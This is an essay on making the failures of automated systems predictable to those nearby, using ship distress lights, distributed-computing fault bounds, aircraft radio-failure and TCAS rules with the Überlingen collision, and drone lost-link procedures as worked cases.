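# Making the failures of AI systems predictable to others who share their environment

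## What it means to fail predictably

A ship that loses its engine or steering at night shows two red lights, one above the other, visible from every direction. By day the crew hoists two black balls instead. The international collision regulations class such a ship as "not under command", meaning that something out of the ordinary has left it unable to manoeuvre as the rules require, so it cannot keep out of other vessels' way. Any vessel may put itself in this class, according to Nautical Know How's *Rule 27*, a plain-English guide for sailors, and the lights are not a call for help, for which the regulations have separate signals. A ship under engine power must keep clear of a vessel showing them, and the U.S. Coast Guard describes this as a duty of the ship that can still steer rather than a privilege of the disabled one.

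The signal belongs to a *fallback behavior*, which is what a system does by default when it can no longer carry out its task as intended. Automated systems need fallbacks too. A drone may lose its radio link, a driverless car may lose track of its lane, or a language-model agent (a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools) may lack permission for its next step. The people and machines nearby then have to guess what the system will do. A *published fallback* is one stated in advance where those affected can learn it. Should AI systems have published fallbacks, as ships do?

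Shipping already faces a version of the question. In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization, the UN shipping agency, adopted a safety code for remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships, announced in its *New international framework will regulate ships*. The code took effect on 1 July 2026, is voluntary for now, and covers ships of 500 gross tonnage or more (U.S. Coast Guard, 2026). It incorporates the existing collision regulations by reference, including the lights and shapes meant for human eyes, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Passes Non-Mandatory Safety Code for Autonomous Ships*. So a crewless ship that loses its steering is still meant to show the two red lights. The code does not yet require the ship's navigation system to interpret another ship's horn or radio call, and most such systems cannot. Fallback arrangements are central to the case an owner must make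 for approval, according to *What IMO's MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*, by the ship-classification society DNV.

### Trigger, announcement, action, ending

Any fallback can be described by what triggers it, how others learn of it, what the system then does, and how the fallback ends.

For the ship, the trigger is the loss of the ability to manoeuvre, as the people aboard judge it. The announcement is the pair of lights. The US rule for inland waters, which OpenJurist's *33 USC 2027* reproduces, adds sidelights and a sternlight if the ship is still making way through the water, so an observer can tell whether it is drifting or moving and, if it is moving, roughly where it is heading. A ship that has not failed, but whose work limits its movements, shows red, white and red lights. Boats under 12 metres need not show any of these lights unless they are engaged in diving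 operations.

Other crews learn less from the lights about what the ship will do next and when the failure will end. They know the ship will not give way, but not whether it will drift, anchor or carry on in a slow curve. The failure ends when the crew regains control and takes the lights down, but the signal doesn't indicate how long that will take. Ships can manage with this little information because they are usually far apart and slow. A car stopped in a lane, or a program holding a lock on a shared file, leaves others less room to work around it.

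### Predictable and legible

"Predictable" has a near neighbor that people often confuse with it. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, separated the two for robots that move among people. Write G for the robot's goal and ξ for the path it takes. Motion is predictable if it is the path an observer would expect, given the goal:

the ξ that maximizes P(ξ | G)

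Motion is legible if an observer who has seen only part of the path can already tell the goal:

a high P(G | ξ so far)

Dragan and her coauthors assumed that people expect efficient movement, so that the probability of a path ξ given a goal G falls exponentially with the path's cost, P(ξ | G) ∝ exp(−C(ξ)). The most predictable path is then the one with the lowest cost. Legibility depends on the opposite inference, from the movement so far to the goal, which they calculated with Bayes' rule, P(G | ξ so far) ∝ P(ξ so far | G) × P(G). They scored the legibility of a whole movement by averaging the probability of the true goal along the way, with more weight on the early moments.

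When a robot arm reaches for the right-hand one of two adjacent cups, a straight reach is the shortest path and the predictable one, because anyone who knows the goal will expect it. But for the first half of the movement, an observer who doesn't know the goal can't tell which cup the arm is reaching for. An arc that swings out to the right is longer and a little odd, but more legible, because it shows the goal almost at once. The experiments confirmed that predictability and legibility can conflict. Both seem to be worth having. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, tested motion with these properties in a physical task that people and a robot did together, and found better performance and higher ratings for trust and comfort. The thesis also extends the mathematics of legibility to deceptive motion, which leads an observer to infer the wrong goal.

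A published rule about what a system does when it fails makes the failure predictable only to people who know that the trigger has occurred. If a ship's engine dies and the crew leaves the ordinary running lights on, the officer on an approaching ship may know the rule book by heart and still think the vessel could turn aside at any moment. The red lights for a disabled ship would let the officer recognize the failure. A fallback that is described in a manual but not signaled when it happens may therefore help very little.

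### Why the choice can be arbitrary

Nothing about two red lights makes them the natural sign of a broken engine. Two blue ones would have done as well, provided that every mariner learned them. The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of conventions around this feature in 1969, and his account is arguably still the received view, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026). His definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns a regularity R in how the members of a group behave when a certain situation keeps coming up. R is a convention if, each time the situation arises:

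1. everyone follows R;
2. everyone expects the others to follow it;
3. everyone has roughly the same preferences among the possible combinations of actions;
4. everyone wants R followed by all, so long as all but one at most are following it;
5. everyone would equally have wanted some rival regularity followed by all, had all but one at most been following that instead.

All of this must also be *common knowledge*: each member knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on upward.

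A dropped telephone call is a small failure and a standard example of a coordination problem. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, the conversation is over. Each would rather the other paid for the call, but would sooner pay than not talk. Suppose the one who waits gets a payoff of 2, the one who calls gets 1, and both get 0 if they fail to connect. Either person calling while the other waits is then a good outcome, and neither outcome is better overall. A rule that the original caller redials would solve the problem, and so would the opposite rule. It helps that both callers notice the break at the same moment, whereas at first only the people aboard know of a steering failure.

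Critics have disputed nearly every clause of Lewis's definition, and a few of their objections matter for fallbacks. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objected that conventions concern what people *should* do, which the definition leaves out. Many published fallbacks are law as well as habit. For example, a captain has to keep clear of a disabled ship whether or not that suits her. Mandy Simons and Kevin Zollman argued that arbitrariness comes in degrees. This is true of fallbacks, since stopping a car on the shoulder is better than stopping it in the fast lane, even though the two may be equally predictable. The economist Robert Sugden pointed to conventions that settle conflicts in which each side would be happiest if the other always yielded. *Right of way*, a rule that says which of two parties on conflicting paths may continue and which must give way, can work like that, as it does when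 a pedestrian steps out in front of a cautious driverless car. Conventions can also develop without anyone laying them down, even in groups of AI agents.

### The cost of guessing

A published fallback might reduce the losses that a machine's failure causes its neighbors. Suppose a machine fails on a shared path, and a neighbor must guess whether it will hold its position or withdraw. A wrong guess causes a loss of 10, in whatever unit suits the case, and a right guess causes none. At even odds, the expected loss is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the operator has published that the machine holds its position, and machines of this type do so 95% of the time, a neighbor that plans on this has an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The reduction would be the same if the operator had published that the machine withdraws, and it did so as often.

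The saving of 4.5 depends on how little the neighbor knew beforehand. If experience had already shown that such machines hold nine times in ten, guessing would cost only 1, and publication would save 0.5. The saving also depends on how much the neighbor relies on the published behavior. A neighbor who trusts it may pass closer and faster, and if that raises the cost of a wrong guess from 10 to 100, the expected cost rises back to 5. Apart from any time saved by the closer pass, the gain is then gone, even though the machine is as reliable as before.

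### What predictable failure is worth to computers

In distributed computing, where many machines share one job, one can prove how many extra machines a system needs when failures are unpredictable. Suppose a bank keeps its accounts on several machines so that service continues when some of them break. The working machines must agree on which deposits and withdrawals took place, and in what order. The number of machines the bank needs to survive f failures depends on how predictably they fail.

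If broken machines simply crash, a replicated system needs 2f + 1 machines to tolerate f failures. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, explains why. The system has to proceed without f replies, because f machines may have crashed. But the machines that didn't reply may only be slow, and f of the machines that did reply may crash later. So f + 1 machines must take part in each transaction to ensure that at least one survives with a record of it. Adding the f machines that may not reply gives 2f + 1.

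A *Byzantine failure* is worse because the machine may do anything, including sending different messages to different parties. Tolerating f of these failures takes 3f + 1 machines, and *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explains why. The system must again go ahead without f replies, but the silent machines may be sound, so f of the replies it has may be false. The true replies must outnumber the false ones, so there must be at least f + 1 of them, which together with f false replies and f silent machines makes 3f + 1. With f = 1 and only three machines, the bank might receive two replies, one giving a balance of 100 and the other 900, and have no way to tell which is right. With a fourth machine, it can wait for three replies, at least two of which will be true.

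There is also a better case than the crash. Schneider, in *Byzantine Generals in Action*, a paper of 1984, defined a *fail-stop* processor by three properties. It halts before any error becomes visible to the others; the others can detect that it has halted; and part of its storage survives where they can read it and take over the work. A job then needs only f spare machines. (Some later papers use "fail-stop" for a plain crash, without the guarantee of detection.)

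| Type of failure | What the other machines can count on | Machines for a one-machine job | f = 1 | f = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-stop | It halts, and they can detect this | f + 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Crash | It halts, but looks the same as a slow machine | 2f + 1 | 3 | 11 |
| Byzantine | Nothing | 3f + 1 | 4 | 16 |

Each row requires f more machines than the one above it. The bank needs f fewer machines for crashes than for Byzantine failures because it knows what a failed machine will do. It needs f fewer again for fail-stop failures because it can also tell that the machine has failed. The difference between these two kinds of knowledge is close to the difference between predictable and legible.

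The numbers depend on assumptions, especially about timing. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer, in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), proved the figures 2f + 1 and 3f + 1 for networks in which message delays have a limit that is either unknown or holds only after some unknown moment. If everyone knows the limit from the start, the machines can reach agreement despite any number of crashes, because a machine that stays silent past the deadline must have crashed. If there is no limit, no deterministic method can guarantee agreement after even a single crash. Byzantine failures still require 3f + 1 machines when the limit is known, unless the machines can use unforgeable signatures on their messages.

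The other large assumption is that machines fail independently. Five copies of the same program share its bugs, so one bad input can make all five fail. Castro and Liskov therefore advised giving each machine different software, a different administrator and a different master password.

Engineers have to build fail-stop behavior because most real processors are not even good approximations of it, as Schneider admitted. His design runs the same program on k + 1 processors and sends the results to 2k + 1 others, which store them and halt the whole group if the results disagree. The group is guaranteed to fail cleanly as long as no more than k of its processors fail. Some of the money saved on spare machines therefore goes into making each machine fail cleanly. Tolerating Byzantine failures, meanwhile, mostly takes extra hardware rather than extra time. A file system that Castro and Liskov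 built to survive them ran only 3% slower than an ordinary one on a single machine. The proofs also cover the worst thing a machine could possibly do, which few broken cars or drones will ever do, so they are better evidence that predictable failure helps on a road than of how much it helps.

### Three objections

People who know a system's fallback can exploit it, either by taking advantage of a system that is sure to yield or by triggering the fallback on purpose. Castro and Liskov described a similar attack on computer networks, in which an attacker delays messages from healthy machines until the other machines classify them as faulty and exclude them.

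Many systems with the same trigger may also switch to their fallback behavior at the same moment. Each then does what its neighbors expected, and the harm comes from so many doing it at once.

Finally, a system may not do what its operator announced. This can be hard to catch while it is happening. In Liskov's account of Byzantine machines, the messages that cause trouble are the ones that look entirely valid.

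## Aircraft: radio failure and collision-avoidance rules

An aircraft in distress has the right of way over all other air traffic, much as other ships must keep clear of one showing two red lights. In the United States this is part of 14 CFR 91.113, which mostly covers working aircraft whose paths conflict. Two pilots who meet head-on must both turn right. A pilot who overtakes must also turn right, and the aircraft in front has the right of way. When two aircraft of the same category converge at about the same altitude, the one on the other's right has the right of way. Between categories, *Right-of-way rules* (eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations) roughly gives priority to aircraft that are less able to get out of the way. Balloons come before everything else, gliders before anything with an engine, and airships before other powered aircraft, except those towing or refuelling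 another. Small drones must yield to all of them.

Turning right is a convention in Lewis's sense, since turning left would have worked as well. The balloon, however, comes first because a balloonist can hardly steer. The drafters also expected some pilots to abuse the rules. When two aircraft are approaching to land, the lower one has the right of way, but its pilot must not use this to cut in front of another that is on final approach.

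All of this depends on pilots seeing each other. Two jets approaching each other at a combined 900 knots close a 10-kilometre gap in about 22 seconds, and in cloud their pilots may see nothing. Airliners therefore normally fly under *instrument flight rules* (IFR), where a controller on the ground assigns each aircraft a route and an altitude by radio.

### When the radio fails

The fallback for a lost radio is 14 CFR 91.185. The trigger is the loss of two-way radio contact during a flight under IFR. The pilot announces it by setting the transponder, the device on board that answers radar signals, to code 7600, which shows up on the controller's screen. (Drones that lose their control link have a code of their own, 7400.)

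A pilot whose radio fails in clear air, or who reaches clear air later, must continue by sight and land as soon as practicable. A pilot who remains in cloud must continue the flight, and eCFR's *IFR operations* sets out how to choose a route, an altitude and a time to descend.

The pilot flies the route in the last clearance received. If the controller was steering the aircraft with headings (*vectoring*) when the radio failed, the pilot flies straight from there to the point or airway the controller was aiming for. A pilot with no assigned route takes the one the controller said to expect or, failing that, the one in the flight plan. On each stretch, the pilot flies at the highest of three altitudes: the last one the controller assigned, the minimum for instrument flight there, and any the controller said to expect.

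Take a flight that leaves at 10:00 in solid cloud, with a flight plan that allows an hour and a half. The controller has cleared it by way of points P and Q to point R, where the approach to the destination begins. The assigned altitude is 6,000 feet, and the controller has told the pilot to expect 8,000 feet ten minutes after takeoff. At 10:12, while the controller is vectoring the aircraft toward P, the radio dies. The pilot sets 7600, flies straight to P and follows the cleared route through Q to R. The altitude changes with the minimum for each leg:

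| Leg | Assigned (feet) | Minimum (feet) | Expected (feet) | Altitude flown (feet) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To P | 6,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| P to Q, over mountains | 6,000 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Q to R | 6,000 | 5,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |

Suppose a tailwind brings the aircraft to R at 11:20. The pilot circles there at 8,000 feet until 11:30, the arrival time calculated from the flight plan, and then descends to land. If the controller had earlier told the pilot to expect further clearance at 11:40, the pilot would wait until then.

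The controller has every number in this calculation too and, without any radio contact, can keep other traffic away from those altitudes along the route and leave the approach free from 11:30. *Two-way Radio Communications Failure*, a section of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, explains that controllers handle a silent aircraft on the assumption that its pilot is following 91.185. A controller who sees code 7600 knows much more about what will happen next than a crew that sees a ship's two red lights, because the pilot and controller already have the same information.

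The pilot and controller don't share quite all the facts the rule depends on. If the cloud breaks near Q, the pilot may land at a closer airport, and the controller can't see the weather from the cockpit. The rule also refers to the last clearance the pilot *received*. Suppose the controller's last message was an instruction to climb to 12,000 feet, and the pilot didn't reply. The pilot will climb if only the aircraft's transmitter has failed, but not if the receiver has failed, because then the pilot never heard the instruction. Radar should soon show whether the aircraft is climbing, but until then the pilot and controller can't be sure they are applying the rule to the same facts, even though both know it. A pilot who judges the failure to be an emergency may also depart from the rule as far as the emergency requires.

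### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Controllers also make mistakes, so airliners carry a further fallback that works without them, the *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (TCAS). Its history begins with a 1956 collision between two airliners over the Grand Canyon that killed 128 people. According to the FAA's booklet on TCAS, early designs were impractical, partly because the two aircraft have to coordinate their manoeuvres, which requires a reliable link between them. Congress made TCAS compulsory after another collision, over Cerritos, California, in 1986. The requirement has covered airliners with more than 30 passenger seats in US airspace since the end of 1993 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018).

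TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left until the closest approach:

τ = distance ÷ closing speed

Two jets 8 nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have τ = 8/960 of an hour, or 30 seconds. Because the alarm is set by time rather than distance, a crew gets as much notice of a fast jet as of a slow propeller plane. According to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, Europe's air traffic organisation, the crew first gets a *traffic advisory*, nominally 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. It prompts them to look for the other aircraft, but they are not yet allowed to manoeuvre. If the danger persists, they get a *resolution advisory*, such as "climb, climb". The design assumes that the pilot responds within five seconds and then climbs or descends at 1,500 feet per minute.

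If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units must choose opposite directions. Each sends the other a message once a second for as long as its advisory lasts. A unit that has chosen to climb, for example, sends a message that restricts the other to descending. Before choosing, each unit checks whether it has received such a message. If it has, it takes the direction left open; otherwise, it chooses based on the geometry of the two flight paths. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly before the other, and the second takes the opposite direction.

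Occasionally both units detect the conflict at the same moment and select the same direction, such as up. The unit with the higher transponder address, a 24-bit number that identifies the aircraft, then reverses its selection. The address has nothing to do with which aircraft is better placed to descend, but this arbitrary rule works because every manufacturer builds it in.

A controller can look up beforehand which way an aircraft with a failed radio will go. This isn't possible for two aircraft avoiding a collision, because only the procedure they will use to decide is published.

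### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002 this procedure worked as designed, and two aircraft collided anyway. A Boeing 757 was carrying cargo from Bergamo to Brussels with two pilots aboard. A Tupolev 154 was on its way from Moscow to Barcelona with 60 passengers and nine crew. Both were at 36,000 feet near Lake Constance in southern Germany, under the control of Zurich. The last minute, which BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) reconstructs from the recorders for the German air accident bureau, went as follows:

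| Time (UTC) | Boeing | Tupolev |
|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | | Controller begins an instruction to descend quickly to 35,000 feet |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS: "descend, descend" | Crew starts down; TCAS: "climb, climb" |
| 21:35:03 | Descending | Controller repeats the instruction; crew acknowledges |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS: "increase descent" | Descending |
| 21:35:19 | Crew reports the TCAS descent to Zurich | Descending |
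| 21:35:24 | Descending | TCAS: "increase climb" |
| 21:35:32 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people aboard the two aircraft died.

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. A copilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was calling for a climb, and the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Six seconds after the advisory, the pilot at the controls pulled back, and the descent stopped getting steeper. Then the controller repeated the instruction, and the pilot pushed forward again. The controller also told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right, when it was on their left. Neither crew had yet told the controller about its advisory. The Boeing's crew reported theirs 23 seconds after receiving it, 13 seconds before the collision.

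Each crew was following a valid convention, but the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller and the Boeing's obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They would probably have stayed apart if both crews had followed either one of these conventions. The Tupolev had lost 1,110 feet by the time of the collision, so if the Boeing had carried no TCAS and stayed at 36,000 feet, with everything else the same, the Tupolev would have passed roughly 1,110 feet below it. If both crews had followed TCAS, the Tupolev would have gone above 36,000 feet while the Boeing went below.

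So having two conventions without a ranking was worse than having one for these two aircraft, but not for air traffic as a whole. The safety studies that the FAA summarises found that TCAS causes some near collisions, but that the total is less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS. A second convention can be well worth having even if it occasionally clashes with the first, and ranking the two removes much of the remaining risk.

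The missing ranking was one of several causes. BFU also faulted air traffic control for noticing the conflict too late, and the Swiss air navigation company because it had for years tolerated one controller working alone at quiet times of night while the other rested.

The Tupolev's pilots and navigator had all had TCAS training within the previous two years, though none of them had flown full simulated flights as part of it. BFU called the regulations on TCAS "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that ambiguity in the international rules had led national regulators and equipment makers to different readings of what a pilot should do. Whether a crew gave priority to TCAS or to the controller could therefore depend on which rules and manuals they had learned from, and the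 other crew had no way to know.

### Ranking the instructions and repairing the software

Guidance from the airlines' association IATA now requires a pilot to follow the advisory even against a controller's instruction, to report it immediately, and to return to the last assigned altitude once TCAS announces "clear of conflict". US guidance gives the advisory the same priority, except when complying would endanger the flight or the pilot can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

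Controllers have a matching rule. In the US, a controller who learns that a crew is following an advisory must not contradict it. Once the manoeuvre has begun, responsibility for keeping that aircraft apart from others passes from the controller to the crew. It returns to the controller when, for example, the aircraft is back at its assigned altitude. The controller still has to hear about the advisory in time to avoid contradicting it.

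Pilots could still ignore the ranking, so engineers also changed the software. Once the Tupolev was descending, the best remedy would have been to change the Boeing's advisory from a descent to a climb. Version 7.0 of TCAS could reverse advisories, but it had a weakness when two aircraft at nearly the same height were both climbing or both descending and only one pilot was following the advisory. The FAA traces the fix to Überlingen and to a 2001 near collision in Japan, where a pilot also flew against the advisory.

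Once both aircraft have advisories, normally only the unit with the lower address may start a reversal. This arbitrary rule settles ties well when both aircraft cooperate, but it made it harder to fix failures in which one did not. EUROCONTROL's *SIR Final Report* (2004) found that, because of this rule, the first proposed fix could improve only half of the cases in one class of failures. Version 7.1 makes an exception to the rule for this kind of chase.

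Version 7.1 also replaced the spoken advisory "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off", because pilots had sometimes responded to the old words by climbing or descending faster. The standard for version 7.1 appeared in June 2008, and Europe made it compulsory for larger civil aircraft in December 2015, thirteen years after the collision. In November 2022, the UN aviation agency ICAO added a successor, ACAS X, to the international standards through *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV*. ACAS X keeps the address rule, so old and new units can still coordinate.

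### How often pilots comply

The ranking is clear now, but pilots often fail to carry out the advisory fully or on time. *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace and found 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds. It judged the responses first by a strict method, which compared the aircraft's vertical speed after eight seconds with the required one, and then by a milder method, which allowed for the pilot's reaction time and the limits on how quickly an airliner should accelerate.

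| Response after 8 seconds | Strict method | Milder method |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| None | not separate | 9% |
| Opposite | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The strict method can fail a pilot who does exactly what the designers assumed. To descend at 1,500 feet per minute from level flight, the aircraft must reach a vertical speed of 25 feet per second. At a quarter of the acceleration of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, that takes 25 ÷ 8 ≈ 3.1 seconds. With five seconds to react, the total is 8.1 seconds, just over the limit.

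Most of the "opposite" responses were late ones. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when a level-off advisory comes may still be climbing eight seconds later, although its pilot is already reducing the climb. For advisories to stop climbing, the share of opposite responses fell from 42% at eight seconds to 14% at sixteen. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, publicised the 38% and the 34% and called the trend alarming. The 34% mostly reflects slow responses, and the 1% from the milder method is a better estimate of how often pilots go the wrong way.

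Even the milder method gives cause for worry. Both aircraft at Überlingen had been in level flight, where a pilot must start a climb or descent rather than adjust one already under way. In the European data, 38 aircraft in level flight received an advisory to climb or descend. Two pilots complied fully, 11 responded too weakly, 24 did not respond and one went the opposite way. The numbers are small, and the timing of these events is coarse because the radar updates only every four seconds. But the responses seemed to affect how closely aircraft passed. Among the closest encounters with a climb advisory, the average vertical gap was 625 feet in the two cases where the pilot complied and 297 feet in the 17 where the pilot did not respond.

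Pilots report following advisories more often than the radar data shows. In a survey of 3,800 pilots from 95 countries, summarised in EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Not Followed*, 15% of advisories went unfollowed. The most common reason, given in 45% of those cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft. That can't be the whole explanation, because in the radar data pilots did no better with climb advisories at high altitude, where traffic is harder to spot in time. Seeing the other aircraft also doesn't reliably prevent a collision. The Tupolev's commander reported the Boeing in sight almost a minute before the two aircraft collided.

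Even this imperfect compliance depends on a good deal of support. Every pilot in the BFU report held a licence with ratings and an expiry date, and had periodic checks. Pilots and controllers also learn matching rules. Regulators decide which aircraft must carry TCAS and which version, so a crew doesn't choose its own tie-break. Airlines can also check how their crews responded by analysing recorded flight data with a method published by IATA and EUROCONTROL.

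Where that support is weaker, compliance may be lower. By the milder method, airline crews followed 59% of advisories and business-jet crews 40%, although Michalski and Drozdowski did not investigate why. Training also has gaps. *TCAS RA Survey*, an account of the pilot survey, reports that pilots train only about 30% of the time for the harder advisories that take an aircraft through the other's altitude. About 5% of the pilots who had been involved in an advisory that was not followed reported no TCAS training in the previous five years.

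These conventions also coordinate few parties. One controller at a time handles an aircraft whose radio has failed. In 84% of the European encounters, only one of the two aircraft received an advisory, so the two collision-avoidance units had nothing to coordinate. No aircraft in the year of data had to avoid two others at once.

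## Drones that lose contact with their pilots

The pilot of a large drone flies it from the ground through a radio link. If that link fails, which is called a *lost link*, nobody can change the drone's course, whereas a pilot on board an aircraft can still fly it after a radio failure. The drone then follows instructions that its operator programmed beforehand. Under current plans for cargo drones, the link also carries the pilot's conversation with air traffic control, so a lost link may cut off that conversation too, although the pilot and controller can still telephone each other.

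For years, each US operator agreed lost-link instructions with the FAA separately, for a particular aircraft and mission. Many drones turned back to base, others kept to their route, and the timing varied too. *UAS Contingency Management*, by Fern, Rorie and Shively, mentions incident reports of drones that changed heading unexpectedly or left their assigned altitude after losing the link. It also cites the 2010 flight of an MQ-8B Fire Scout, a US Navy helicopter drone, into restricted airspace around Washington, D.C., as a case in which a drone did not follow its lost-link procedure as the crew expected.

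Controllers knew less than the crews about where a drone would go if it lost contact. The certificates under which these drones flew had no standard format and were not meant to give controllers that information (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2019, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements Terminal Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*). Controllers had earlier told FAA researchers that it mattered which procedure a drone followed, but that knowing the procedure mattered more. This is roughly what Lewis's account of conventions predicts.

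### From a fading signal to a new route

A drone's link to its pilot often deteriorates before it is lost. Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, compare this to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel, where the sound breaks up before the call drops. A lost-link procedure therefore needs a *decision time*, the longest that a link may stay bad before it counts as lost. A working paper presented to an ICAO panel in 2020 set this at 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport, and at 240 seconds en route.

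A short decision time risks sending drones into their fallback over brief interruptions. If the decision time is long, a drone keeps flying without a pilot while its transponder still shows nothing wrong. At 160 knots, it travels 1.3 nautical miles in 30 seconds and 10.7 nautical miles in 240 seconds.

When the decision time runs out, the drone switches its transponder to the lost-link code, 7400. It then generally stays on its existing route for a set period, so that controllers and other pilots can notice and make room. After that, it begins its contingency route, which may lead to another airport or to a point where it circles, or may be the rest of the flight plan. If the link comes back, the pilot and the controller have to agree on how the drone will rejoin its planned route, and the episode ends only once it has rejoined. If the link does not come back, the drone has to land by itself.

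The ICAO paper built on the radio-failure rules for crewed aircraft, because controllers already know them. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, drew on that paper for its own guidance, DO-400 (2023), which covers every phase of a flight and gives separate steps for the drone, its pilot and the controller. Sakakeeny and colleagues paraphrase the drone's steps when it is arriving from another airport:

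1. Continue to the end of the last clearance.
2. If already on a standard arrival route, a published path into a busy area, complete it.
3. Fly to the initial approach fix, the point where the published approach named in the flight plan begins.
4. Fly that approach and land.

A controller who has the flight plan and the charts can work out this whole route in advance. The last step was still partly a goal when Sakakeeny and colleagues wrote, because no landing system had been certified for routine use without a pilot.

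### How much the choice of fallback matters

Fern and colleagues compared four fallbacks in a simulator at NASA. Their subjects were twelve retired controllers who had all worked the crowded Southern California airspace that the simulator reproduced. In each 17-minute run, the controller guided airliners down toward Los Angeles while one drone, modelled on the Predator, crossed the sector at 110 knots. Each controller worked through five conditions twice and then ranked the fallbacks.

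| What went wrong | What the drone did | When | Controllers' ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Flew as planned | – | – |
| Lost link | Kept its course and changed altitude by 1,000 feet | After 1 minute | 1 (best) |
| Lost link | Turned back to base | After 8 minutes | 2 |
| Lost link | Turned back to base | After 1 minute | 3 |
| Drop in oil pressure | Descended about 10,000 feet to land inside the sector | At once | 4 |

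None of the fallbacks significantly affected the traffic. The researchers counted losses of separation, in which two aircraft come within 3 nautical miles of each other horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. They also measured how long other aircraft spent in the sector, how far they flew and how quickly the controller accepted new ones. The average distance flown was between 35.7 and 36.0 nautical miles in all five conditions. Controllers rated their workload slightly higher when nothing went wrong than when something did, though that difference was not significant either.

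Yet the controllers clearly preferred the drone that kept its course. Their average rankings for safety, efficiency and workload all followed the same order, from the smallest and latest manoeuvre to the largest and most sudden.

Fern and colleagues gave several reasons why the fallback may still make a difference. These controllers were unusually experienced and were used to making room for slow police helicopters. Every run included a drone, even when nothing failed, so its presence alone may have pushed the controllers' workload to its maximum. The study used only one traffic pattern, with no scripted conflicts. Most of the fallbacks were ones the FAA had already accepted because they disturbed traffic little. The researchers didn't include a deliberately disruptive fallback for comparison, such as circling on the spot, so they couldn't tell whether their measures would have detected a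 real problem.

The sample was also small. The averages work out to about 20 losses of separation in 24 runs when the drone turned back after one minute, and 11 in 24 runs when it made an emergency landing. This nearly twofold difference was not statistically significant. Controllers liked the emergency landing least of the fallbacks, even though it had fewer losses of separation than turning back after one minute.

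Thompson and colleagues included a fallback that disrupted traffic. At the FAA's Technical Center, ten working controllers handled simulated traffic around Oakland, California, in pairs, one on departures and the other on arrivals. The researchers had added notes to the published charts that crewed aircraft use, with the steps a drone would follow if it lost its link. On one departure chart, for example, a drone that lost its link before a point called ALTAM would fly there, head straight to another named point, join the approach and land back at Oakland. If it lost its link after ALTAM, it would continue with its flight plan.

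At the end, the controllers ranked the situations from easiest to hardest:

| Situation | Average rank (1 = easiest) |
|---|---|
| No lost link | 1.0 |
| Arriving drone continues as planned | 2.8 |
| Departing drone returns to the airport | 3.5 |
| Departing drone circles once, then returns | 3.9 |
| Passing drone diverts to a nearby airport | 5.2 |
| Two drones lose their links at overlapping times | 5.4 |
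| Arriving drone lands against the flow of traffic | 6.2 |

The last case shows how a fallback can go out of date. The drone's operator had filed an arrival to suit the forecast wind. After the link failed, the wind shifted and the airport reversed its direction of traffic, but nobody could update the drone's instructions, so it flew the arrival stored in its memory. Although the controllers knew exactly what it would do, they still appear to have held other aircraft on the ground while it came in. An average of 20 aircraft took off per run, compared with about 26 in the other arrival runs.

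Having a returning drone circle first, to give controllers time to prepare, made much less difference. There were five losses of separation when drones circled and eight when they didn't, too few to compare statistically, and the controllers found the circling slightly harder to handle. They did appreciate that the procedure stayed the same within a run. Thompson and colleagues recommended letting each airport choose its own lost-link procedure, provided that it is the same for every airline there.

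All ten controllers thought published charts were a workable way to tell them what a drone would do. But they could talk to the drones' pilots by radio throughout the simulation, so they rarely looked at the lost-link notes. The simulation is therefore better evidence about which manoeuvres are disruptive than about whether a published note is enough when the pilot can't be reached.

### Getting the route to the controller in time

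A companion study by Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues (2020), *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements En Route Human-in-the-Loop*, covered aircraft cruising at high altitude, where a lost-link route may be long and specific to one flight. The researchers examined how soon controllers need that route and how they should receive it. Controllers in earlier FAA research had wanted information that code 7400 doesn't provide: how long a drone would be without its link before showing the code, where it would go, when it would first turn, and what would happen if the link never came back.

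Ten controllers took part, and nearly all had worked with drones before. In each lost-link run they received the new route either one or four minutes after code 7400 appeared. In most runs the drone then left its old route two or four minutes later. The new route had seven elements and arrived on the controller's display, on a sheet of paper from a supervisor, or by voice from the drone's pilot.

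The controller had to enter the route into the air traffic computer, which could then alert the neighboring sectors along the route. A route that came through the display took only a few clicks to enter, but the others had to be typed in and often corrected.

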